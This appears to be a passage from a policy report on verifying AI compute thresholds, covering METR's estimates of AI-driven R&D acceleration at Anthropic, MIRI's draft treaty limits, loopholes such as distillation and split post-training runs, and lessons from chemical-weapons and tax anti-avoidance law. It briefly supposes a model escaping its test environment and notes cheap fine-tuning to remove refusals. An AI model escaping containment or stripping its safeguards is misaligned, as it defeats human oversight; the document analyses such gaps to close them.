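Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a waiting period needs much the same records as a compute cap, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden research on unmonitored chips. With complete logs of which model ran each job and when, an auditor could search for jobs the new model ran during its waiting period. It would be much harder to establish how much the model had improved and what each job was for.

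Anthropic has published some figures of the kind an evaluator would want. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the research work, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). A law could impose a longer wait once that share passed, say, 50 per cent, but it would first have to define "leads" and specify the unit for measuring work. If Claude mostly led short tasks, its share of the tasks would be larger than its share of the hours.

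METR then tried to measure, from inside Anthropic, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

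*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a main estimate of progress at 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. If a law took effect when the pace of progress doubled, Anthropic and a regulator could honestly reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

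Their timing could differ as well. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic did not say until the autumn that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

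METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and outside readers can check even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. A rival government seeking proof of compliance would ask for the same evidence, and Anthropic would have the same reason to refuse.

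## The thresholds in a draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty that would give rival governments a right to evidence that AI companies now keep secret. They drafted it because they believe "the most likely outcome is catastrophe" if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026).

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. The draft has fifteen articles, with notes on each. Scher and colleagues published a conference version in July 2026 with the same limits on new training runs.

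### What the draft limits

Article II defines superintelligence as any AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets this definition, so the working limits apply to training, chips and research.

| Activity | Limit | What the draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | above 10^24 FLOP | ban |
| Post-training run | above 10^23 FLOP | ban |
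| Any other training run | above 10^22 FLOP | report and approval beforehand, approved techniques only |
| Smaller training run | up to 10^22 FLOP | nothing |
| Group of AI chips | more computing power or memory than 16 H100s | a declared site, open to inspection |
| Research towards superintelligence, or that would make cheating easier | no number | monitoring or a ban |

The ban on new models starts at a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's. It would have blocked DeepSeek from training V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but the post-training limit would prevent anyone from changing them much.

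The middle band covers many small models. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, so a new model like it would need permission. The developer would have to submit all its training code and data, with an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector would then both have to approve the run in writing at the site, anywhere in the world. Under the paper's assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s would reach the band's lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, which costs about $5,600 at $2 per chip-hour. A Brazilian university that spent slightly more would need signatures from two foreign governments.

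MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends such low numbers by arguing that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Scher and colleagues call their figures guesses. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Some definitions close gaps that weakened other rules. Developers must count the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so they can't halve the total by switching to 8-bit numbers. The limit on chips covers memory as well as speed. Fourteen of Nvidia's H20s have only about as much computing power as two H100s, but their combined memory of 1,344 GB is above the limit of 1,280 GB, so their owner would have to declare them.

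Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because a group that size would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But the same group would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in only 73 days. The draft allows a group of 16 H100s to go undeclared, so it could be used for a prohibited post-training run in about that time without an inspector ever visiting.

The chip deadline also conflicts with the timetable in an appendix. Article V gives each government 120 days to find every group of more than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site, but registering the smallest of these groups is expected to take until the second year. A government that kept exactly to that timetable would be in breach for months, and its rival could not tell slow progress from concealment.

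### Who changes the numbers and who settles disputes

A new Coalition Technical Body would run the treaty under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Technical Body would test models from the monitored band to learn how capable models trained with a given amount of compute have become. If the results were alarming, its director-general could immediately change the training limits, the chip limit or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

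The Council decides by consensus, so either government could end an emergency change by doing nothing. Scher and colleagues value consensus because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, but it also makes limits that have become too loose harder to tighten. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If the research ban failed to slow that trend and the two governments disagreed for two years, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the disagreement began.

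The procedure for ordinary changes is less clear. Under Article III, the Technical Body "proposes" new technical definitions, while under Article XIV it may change them unless a Council member vetoes the change. A proposal that one government never answered would probably fail under Article III but take effect under Article XIV.

Article XI deals with disputes over what the treaty means. A government that suspects another of a violation, or finds a situation ambiguous, sends the other government a notice. The recipient must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaint goes to the Council, which can order an inspection with 24 hours' notice, demand that a country give up chips, or call for sanctions.

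Every Council decision needs consensus, and no clause requires an accused member to recuse itself. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of their own sites and any finding against themselves, which no other country could do.

A government whose complaint is blocked could still act alone under Article XII, which allows this as a last resort on "credible evidence" that another government is working towards superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The government may sabotage computers or bomb a data centre, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Under Article II, governments must assume that unauthorised development above the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. A disagreement about how to count FLOP could therefore become a legal justification for an attack, though the attack would have to be necessary and proportionate.

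### Testing the text on four cases

Article IV permits a training run of 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, one per cent below the ban, only if both inspectors approve and every technique in the training code is on a list kept by the Technical Body. A laboratory therefore gains little by staying just under the limit, unlike Nvidia with its H20 chip. Inspection starts at a hundredth of the permitted compute, so the monitored band is much wider than in the 1990 protocol on nuclear tests, which started measurement at a third of the permitted yield.

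The drawback of this protection is that it relies on discretion. Either inspector may refuse a run, and the draft sets no criteria for the decision. China could refuse an American company's run simply to slow the company, and the United States could do the same in return. The Technical Body may also exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving cars or medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP, so companies would have a strong reason to describe their projects that way.

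On paper, if a developer splits one training run among several sites, the compute at all of them counts towards one total, because Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", wherever the chips are. Chips that are "networked to perform workloads together" also count as one group, even over slow connections. Article V forbids governments to break up groups of chips to avoid declaring them, and Article VIII restricts research on training methods that would work outside monitored sites.

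Catching such a run is harder. The chips for a hundred sites with 16 H100s each would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. Even if slow connections cut them to a tenth of their normal efficiency, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days. Some cases would also need judgement. If the sites trained separate copies and a courier carried the results between them once a week, the chips would not be networked in the usual sense. A lawyer could argue that each copy was its own run, though the wording "any computational process" favours counting them together.

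The draft treaty doesn't mention distillation, in which a "student" model is trained on the answers of a "teacher" model. Generating those answers doesn't optimise any parameters, so that compute doesn't count towards the student's total, and neither does the compute used to train the teacher. When DeepSeek distilled a 32-billion-parameter student in 2025, the training took roughly 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. That is about 15 per cent of the draft's monitoring threshold, so a developer could repeat it without telling anyone.

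For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would see the training data, and the Technical Body could leave distillation off its list of approved techniques. Below that threshold, only the research ban might prevent distillation, but it covers improvements to training methods and would not obviously cover the use of a well-known one. The treaty would still limit how capable distilled models could become, by preventing anyone from training stronger teacher models. That limit depends on when the treaty is signed. A treaty signed in December 2026 would leave Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra available as teachers, at least to the companies that own them.

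The draft is weakest against a long series of small post-training runs. The limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to each run, and the draft has no clause for adding successive runs together. Suppose a company improves an old model twelve times, using 9 × 10^21 FLOP each time. Every run is too small to report, but together they use 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, which exceeds the limit for a single run. Sixteen undeclared H100s could do all twelve runs in about eleven weeks.

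An accuser could argue that a planned series of runs is a single "process", because Article II includes "iterative self-play or curriculum training" in its definition of a run. The company could reply that it tested the model after each run and only then decided what to do next, as developers normally do. If that reply succeeded, the accuser would have to rely on Article I, which forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence. That standard is broad, and one side may have a veto on the Council that would apply it.

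### The ban on research

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they include it because limits on compute would not last otherwise. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then in about two and a half years one H100 chip could do what takes 16 today. Before long, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would in any case be wrong. A single invention can also make the limits obsolete without warning. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2.

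Article VIII restricts four kinds of work:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly" increase its abilities or "dramatically" cut the compute it needs
- ways to train AI outside monitored sites or to evade the compute limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the Technical Body would classify each restricted activity as either "controlled", which could continue under monitoring, or "prohibited". Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted if it didn't advance general abilities.

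That exception will not always separate harmless work from dangerous work. Suppose a team looking for new antibiotics finds a way to train its chemistry model with half the compute, and the method works equally well on language models. The team's purpose is exempt, but the method may still be restricted, because the draft doesn't specify how large a reduction in compute counts as "dramatic". The team could ask the Technical Body for a ruling, and Article IX requires each government to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. The team might then be unable to publish the method or explain to other chemists how it built its model.

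Scher and colleagues reply that an expert agency can make such decisions every day and revise the boundary as the field changes, as the American nuclear weapons agency does for nuclear secrets. This is better than letting each government interpret "dramatically" for itself, but researchers would have to learn the boundary from rulings, some of which might be secret. They acknowledge that American courts never settled whether the government may treat privately discovered nuclear information as secret from birth. The government dropped its best-known case, against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979, before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues hope that the ban would do negligible harm outside AI, but accept that it might have to be fairly broad within AI.

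This part has become harder to enforce since the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much through their ordinary use. By September 2026, Claude was leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research work, by the company's own measure. The treaty would let people keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to tell which of a data centre's millions of conversations were prohibited research. Scher and colleagues had warned that once AI could automate much of its own development, a treaty would have to control the use of models as well as their training, with more invasive monitoring than their draft provides.

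### Unequal means of detection

Governments would differ greatly in how well they could check one another. Article X relies heavily on national intelligence services, and few countries have spy satellites or agents who could find a hidden data centre. The Technical Body would give everything it learned to the United States and China, but the draft doesn't guarantee other countries the same access. Those countries would have to trust the United States and China, which also write the rules.

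Even the two leading powers would struggle to find small sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that groups of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Secret research is even harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of many of them, but a team working on a different approach to AI might consist of a few people with ordinary computers.

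The draft treaty would combine many imperfect verification methods. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors inside organisations that used to do AI research. Inspectors could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year to each country, if the Council agreed. People who reported violations would receive legal protection and an offer of asylum abroad.

These methods would probably not work equally well everywhere. An engineer in a country with independent courts and newspapers takes a smaller risk by reporting a secret project than one whose government can imprison their relatives. The draft forbids such retaliation, but a government that is already hiding a project has little reason to obey. One side might therefore expect its own violations to leak while its rival's stayed hidden. The draft also allows lighter inspection of sensitive military sites, and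 acknowledges that other parties may see this as unfair.

### The intergovernmental talks in December 2026

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and governments are discussing much less. Trump and Xi did not conclude a formal AI agreement when they met in Washington in September, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). They did agree to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said the channel was for "SI incidents" (SI stands for super intelligence), while China's State Council called them "AI incidents", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

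Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He wanted a channel through which each side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

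Wider cooperation looks unlikely for now. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal on 2 October, within a week of the summit, and his announcement of the voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six American companies.

Britain is trying a larger forum, the G20 group of major economies, whose presidency it holds in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The proposal calls for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting this agreement ahead of its own AI legislation. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs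 both the United States and China, which makes Trump's position a serious obstacle.

Burnham presented the idea to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, after Britain's AI Security Institute warned him in writing that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model always acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). If so, the compact's independent checks could only measure particular abilities or failures, not certify that a model was safe. Governments would have to agree on which results were bad enough to stop a release.

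Neither the hotline nor the compact has a publicly stated technical threshold, whether in compute, test scores or damage done. Both depend on reporting incidents, so they need at least a definition of an incident. If a model escapes its test environment for a minute and does no harm, the US and Chinese governments could each decide in good faith that it was too minor to report.

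## How an AI threshold could be written to resist gaming

Negotiators defining an AI incident or a forbidden training run could borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 states have joined. Its drafters expected chemists to keep inventing poisons, so they wrote a ban that also covers poisons not on any list.

### A ban based on purpose

Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, and then only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action, however it is made.

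The wording on quantity lets inspectors judge purpose from what they can see. A laboratory that tests antidotes may need a few grams of nerve agent. If inspectors find two tonnes there, they can judge its purpose without knowing the director's intentions.

The treaty also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, but they only determine what states must declare and what inspectors monitor. Using an unlisted chemical as a weapon is still illegal. In March 2018, someone in the English city of Salisbury tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by Soviet chemists. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Novichoks were not on the lists at the time, and *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations, partly to protect their intelligence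 sources and partly to avoid advertising a new poison. According to Chemistry World, the attack still breached the treaty, as did the use of chlorine, also unlisted, in Syria.

In November 2019 the members agreed by consensus to list most of the known Novichoks, which gave inspectors the right to monitor them. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that the new entries omit one family of these agents. States also don't have to declare facilities they have already dismantled, and a month after the attack Russia announced the demolition of the institute where the agents were reportedly developed. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2022) asked whether the listing had solved the treaty's compliance problems or only "temporarily masked" them. These gaps limit what inspectors can see, but they don't make it legal to use a Novichok as a weapon.

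The general purpose criterion has its own weakness because it depends on the list of permitted purposes, which includes "law enforcement including domestic riot control". The treaty defines riot control agents as chemicals whose effects soon wear off, but does not say which other chemicals the police may use. In 2002 Russia ended a siege in a Moscow theatre with a chemical that acts on the central nervous system, and 129 hostages died, according to an American statement reported by LatestLY. The United States suspected some governments of developing such weapons under cover of police work.

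In December 2021 the members voted by 85 to 10 to close the gap. OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) declares that spraying such chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement. The members also asked the treaty's scientific advisers to keep the subject under review, because the decision rests on the current state of science. They settled this meaning of "law enforcement" 19 years after the siege, and Russia rejected the result.

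### Anti-avoidance rules in tax law

Tax authorities have long dealt with people who study a limit and stop just short of it. For much of the twentieth century, British judges accepted this practice. In 1929 one wrote that nobody had the smallest obligation to arrange his affairs so that the tax authorities could "put the largest possible shovel into his stores". Parliament rejected that view in the *Finance Act 2013*, which created a general anti-abuse rule.

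Under the rule, the tax authority, HMRC, first asks whether it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was a main purpose of an arrangement. This is an objective test, so HMRC does not have to prove what anyone intended. Many innocent arrangements meet this test. HMRC must then show that the arrangement is abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Contrived steps and attempts to exploit shortcomings in the law count against the taxpayer. If it is abusive, HMRC taxes the person as if they had done what they would most likely have done without the arrangement.

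HMRC's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020) gives examples of acceptable and abusive tax planning. A hairdresser may set up a company instead of working as a sole trader, and may consider the tax when choosing. A company with losses may not use a complicated series of transactions to sell them to an unconnected company that wants to reduce its tax bill. Cases between such examples are harder to judge. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *The GAAR*, warned that a test of reasonableness would bring "considerable uncertainty into normal tax planning". Phillips and Stewart (2013) thought abuse remained "not clear cut" for anyone whose affairs did not match an example or an established practice. Taxpayers can't remove the doubt by asking in advance, because the rule has no clearance system of its own.

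A similar rule for chip exports would have made Nvidia's H800 hard to defend, because cutting the link speed had no obvious purpose except to avoid the licence requirement.

### Counting everything that went into a model

An AI agreement needs a numerical threshold as well as a purpose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Drafters can make a compute threshold harder to game by changing what counts toward the total.

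*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to get more capability without crossing a compute threshold and proposes a repair for each. The table applies these repairs to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | none given | count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one run or several |
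| Distillation and other reuse of a model | up to about tenfold | cover every student of a teacher above the threshold, or lower the threshold to 10^25 for reused models |
| Expanding a trained model by adding new parameters | 20–76% | lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 for caution |
| Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute at inference | about a hundredfold | add the equivalent training compute to the total |

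Adding up related runs prevents a developer from splitting one large run into several small ones. Pistillo and Villalobos would ignore fine-tuning below 15 per cent because they wanted the smallest amount that reliably improves a model. They took that to be a 2 per cent fall in loss, and used a scaling law in which loss falls with compute to the power of 0.15:

0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144

Under the scaling law for pretraining, a 2 per cent fall in loss takes 14.4 per cent more compute. But the law doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which gave OpenAI's o1 a far higher capability score than GPT-4o at the same loss. A large gain in capability could therefore go unnoticed within a 15 per cent compute allowance.

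A stricter rule would count every operation, including those used to train the original model, but it would affect a huge number of people. At the end of 2024, one website offered more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, anyone who adjusted the largest Llama 3.1 model would exceed it from the first step. An exemption for changes that use less than, say, 1 per cent of the original compute would spare most of these people, but it would also cover training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which takes very little compute.

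Counting inherited compute is hardest for distillation. Adding the teacher's whole training run to the student's total would put a shop's model for sorting complaints over the threshold. The second repair in the table instead lowers the student's threshold tenfold, which still leaves the shop's model far below it. The factor of ten is a rough guess. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, while in another the student needed a fiftieth of its teacher's compute.

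Counting inference compute toward the threshold is the least practical fix. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would count as a 10^26 model if someone ran it with 1,000 times the usual compute on each question. The same model could therefore be legal for one customer and illegal for another. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that regulators would struggle to monitor this, and that developers may find such heavy use too expensive.

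### More than one measure, and a zone below the ban

A rule that applies if a model crosses any one of several limits is harder to avoid than one that applies only if the model crosses all of them. America's first chip rule applied only to fast chips with fast links, so Nvidia had to change only one of the two to avoid it. Pachocki, in a proposal for AI companies, refers to limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" but does not say how to combine them.

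A threshold that applies when a model meets either a loss test or a capability score test would cover the gains after pretraining that Ivanov found at a fixed perplexity. Suppose a rule applied to any OpenAI model with a loss below 0.89 or a score above 145 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It would cover both GPT-4.5, which would meet only the loss test, and o3, which would meet only the score test.

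An early draft of California's SB 1047 had a similar second test. It covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Better algorithms would not have made that test outdated, because it always compared models with those of 2024. But the legislature dropped the test from the final version. Had it stayed, a company might well have disputed what one could "reasonably expect".

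Extra tests also catch more harmless models. If each of three tests wrongly catches 5 per cent of them, and the errors are independent, then together they catch

1 − 0.95^3 ≈ 14 per cent

A reporting zone below the ban reduces the benefit of stopping just short of the limit, since inspectors are already present. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts monitoring at a hundredth of the banned amount of compute. They chose a level that hobbyists would be unlikely to reach by accident, but universities and small companies would reach it often. A narrower zone, starting at a quarter of the limit, would affect fewer people but give inspectors less warning.

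### Purposes and permitted acts

A purpose clause modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would let developers train a model only for a declared purpose, with data and compute that suit that purpose. This would work fairly well for specialised models. For example, a company that declared a weather model but trained it on ten trillion tokens of books and computer code would have to explain why a weather model needed that data. The clause would be nearly useless for a general chatbot, because any data and any amount of compute suit a model meant to do everything.

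A more practical version, based on the tax rule, would apply to how a developer arranges its work. If a main purpose of dividing a project was to stay below a limit, the parts would count as one. Scher and colleagues include a narrow clause of this kind, which forbids governments from breaking up groups of chips to avoid declaring them. A general clause would also cover methods nobody has thought of, but companies would be less certain about what they may do.

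A list of permitted acts can restore some certainty. In the draft treaty, developers in the monitored zone may use only approved training techniques, and the treaty body may exempt fields such as medicine. The chemical treaty's list of permitted purposes included "law enforcement", which shows the risk of vague entries. An entry with a numerical limit, such as "speech recognition models below 10^24 FLOP", is much harder to interpret broadly than "medical AI".

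### Keeping the numbers and their meaning up to date

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should be able to revise compute thresholds quickly, as the European Commission can without a full vote of parliament. Under this proposal, regulators would use capability tests to decide where to set the threshold, but the tests would not replace it, because they can miss unknown dangers.

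*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows a system from banking. International rules let regulators make banks hold more capital when credit grows unusually fast. The AI version would tighten requirements when an index of progress at the leading companies rises quickly. A coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could depart from it, an approach the paper calls "guided discretion". A moving threshold would make it harder for companies to time their releases to avoid the requirements, but it would also make planning harder for honest companies, which schedule large training runs many months ahead.

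When a limit can be revised only by agreement, one government can also block the change. Drafters could avoid this by making the limit tighten automatically each year unless the parties vote to keep it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, the limit could fall at the same rate.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that companies under such a limit would keep discovering better algorithms that they were not allowed to use. If the limit were suddenly relaxed, or a company broke it, AI could advance very quickly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover would therefore also restrict research on pretraining algorithms.

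Every numerical limit also needs an agreed method of measurement. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a common limit on perplexity per token would make Anthropic appear closer to the limit merely because of how its models divide text. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could easily prepare a shared test, but they expect it to be harder to decide which unusual training choices count as cheating. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities, so companies would have to reveal some of their most valuable secrets to them.

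Someone must also make the final decision about what the text means. Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, and note that Pachocki does not name one.

### A model clause

A short article could combine most of these devices. The figures are illustrative, and the "Technical Body" is an expert agency like the one in the draft treaty.

> 1. A developer must declare a model before its counted compute passes the reporting line, keep its training logs and admit inspectors. A developer needs the Technical Body's permission to train any model beyond the approval line.
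> 2. The reporting line is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The approval line is 10^25 FLOP or the test score in Annex A, whichever the model reaches first.
> 3. Counted compute is all computation, by anyone and in any number of runs, that sets or changes a model's parameters or generates private data for its training. It includes the counted compute of any earlier model whose parameters the developer builds on.
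> 4. Both compute lines are ten times lower for a model trained on outputs that anyone collected from a declared model for use in training.
> 5. Anyone who transfers a declared model must report the transfer and pass on the record of its counted compute.
> 6. Separate activities count as one if a main purpose of separating them was to stay below a line and no reasonable developer would otherwise have done so.
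> 7. Annex B sets the method of measurement, and Annex C lists exempt activities. The Technical Body reviews all annexes every six months. The compute lines fall to a third of their previous level each year unless the parties agree otherwise.
> 8. A standing panel decides disputes about this article within 30 days, and its decisions bind the parties.

Suppose a company trains a base model with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP in the first year of the agreement, then uses another 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP for post-training. It distils the result into a smaller model, using 0.15 × 10^25 FLOP in all, and gives that model to an affiliate abroad. The affiliate trains it with another 0.03 × 10^25 FLOP. If the agreement only banned individual runs above 10^25 FLOP, the company and its affiliate could do all of this without telling anyone.

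| Step | Counted compute (10^25 FLOP) | Duty under the model clause |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.9 | declare it, keep logs, admit inspectors |
| Post-training | 1.2 | get permission before going beyond 1.0 |
| Distilled model | 0.15 | declare it before 0.025, get permission before going beyond 0.1 |
| Transfer to the affiliate | 0.15 | report the transfer, hand over the record |
| Affiliate's training | 0.18 | get separate permission before starting |

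Only an accurate measurement can show that the base model is below the approval line. The European margin of 30 per cent would be too wide, so Annex B would have to require accuracy to within about 10 per cent, which would put the true figure at 0.99 at most.

The company needs permission a third of the way through post-training, when the total reaches 10^25. If the Technical Body refuses, the company has to stop there. If it agrees, the company can finish the model and begin distilling it.

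The distilled model needs permission under paragraph 4, even though it uses so little compute that it would normally be below even the reporting line. The affiliate then adds only a fifth of the distilled model's compute, which would not normally make it responsible for the model under the European one-third rule. But under paragraph 3 the affiliate inherits the earlier total, which is already above the lower approval line of 0.1.

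A determined company could still find gaps. If it distilled its model into one with 7 billion parameters, using 5 trillion tokens, training the smaller model would take 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12), or 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the lower reporting line of 2.5 × 10^23. If the smaller model were dangerous, only the test score in Annex A could bring it under the agreement, and nobody would have to run the test.

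The company might also train two models with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP each, one for programming and one for biology, and sell them as a single product that sends each question to the right model. The models share no parameters, so their compute is not added together under paragraph 3. The panel would have to decide under paragraph 6 whether a reasonable developer would have separated them. The company could argue, perhaps correctly, that specialised models are cheaper to run.

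### Who would apply the broad clauses

Paragraph 6 gives the enforcer wide discretion. A government could use it to harass a rival's best laboratory by claiming that two ordinary projects were really one. Drafters could limit this danger by copying two safeguards from the British tax rule, which requires HMRC to prove abuse and to get an independent panel's opinion before making a final decision to apply it.

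However, giving the accused the benefit of the doubt does less harm in tax than in AI. If HMRC wins after three years, it can still collect the money. A government that wins a dispute about a finished model can have the model deleted, but the developer keeps what it learned and may have kept a copy. An AI agreement would therefore need a way for companies to ask for a ruling before the work begins, which the tax rule lacks. To get a ruling, a company would have to describe its plans to officials who might include citizens of a rival country.

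Rival governments may also refuse to accept any common interpreter. After the 2021 vote on chemicals, a Russian diplomat told TASS that such decisions required consensus and that this one would have no "legal or practical meaning". TASS also reported a complaint by Russia's envoy to the OPCW that the decision did not specify which chemicals it covered. He said about 10,000 substances could qualify, including some used in farming and medicine. The missing list was a fair complaint, although a list would have left out chemicals invented later. The American government's *Condition 10(C) Report* says the effort was partly a response to concerns about Iran and Russia, so Russia had little reason to see the majority as neutral. Requiring consensus would have avoided Russia's procedural objection, but it would also have let Russia block the decision.

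The United States and China might accept a panel with an equal number of members appointed by each country and a chair both approve. To discourage delay, the agreement could suspend the disputed training until the panel rules. A rival could also abuse the suspension, since four challenges a year, each lasting up to 30 days, could stop a company's work for up to four months.

### A precise rule and a hidden data centre

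Careful wording cannot help much if inspectors don't know that a data centre exists. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and asked at what size of facility each kind of enforcement would stop working. They concluded that finding hidden chips would fail first, since satellites may miss sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in

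10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. A site with 1,000 chips would need less than ten months.

Many AI chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to particular companies. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which was not meant to be complete, locates only 15 per cent of them. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

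A precise text would still be of some use, because an engineer at a secret site would know that the work was illegal and could report it without having to interpret the word "excessive". But *The Closing Window* (2026) treats the compute limit as only one part of an agreement, alongside measures such as tracking new chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is feasible because so few companies can make the chips. If it worked, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before the agreement began.
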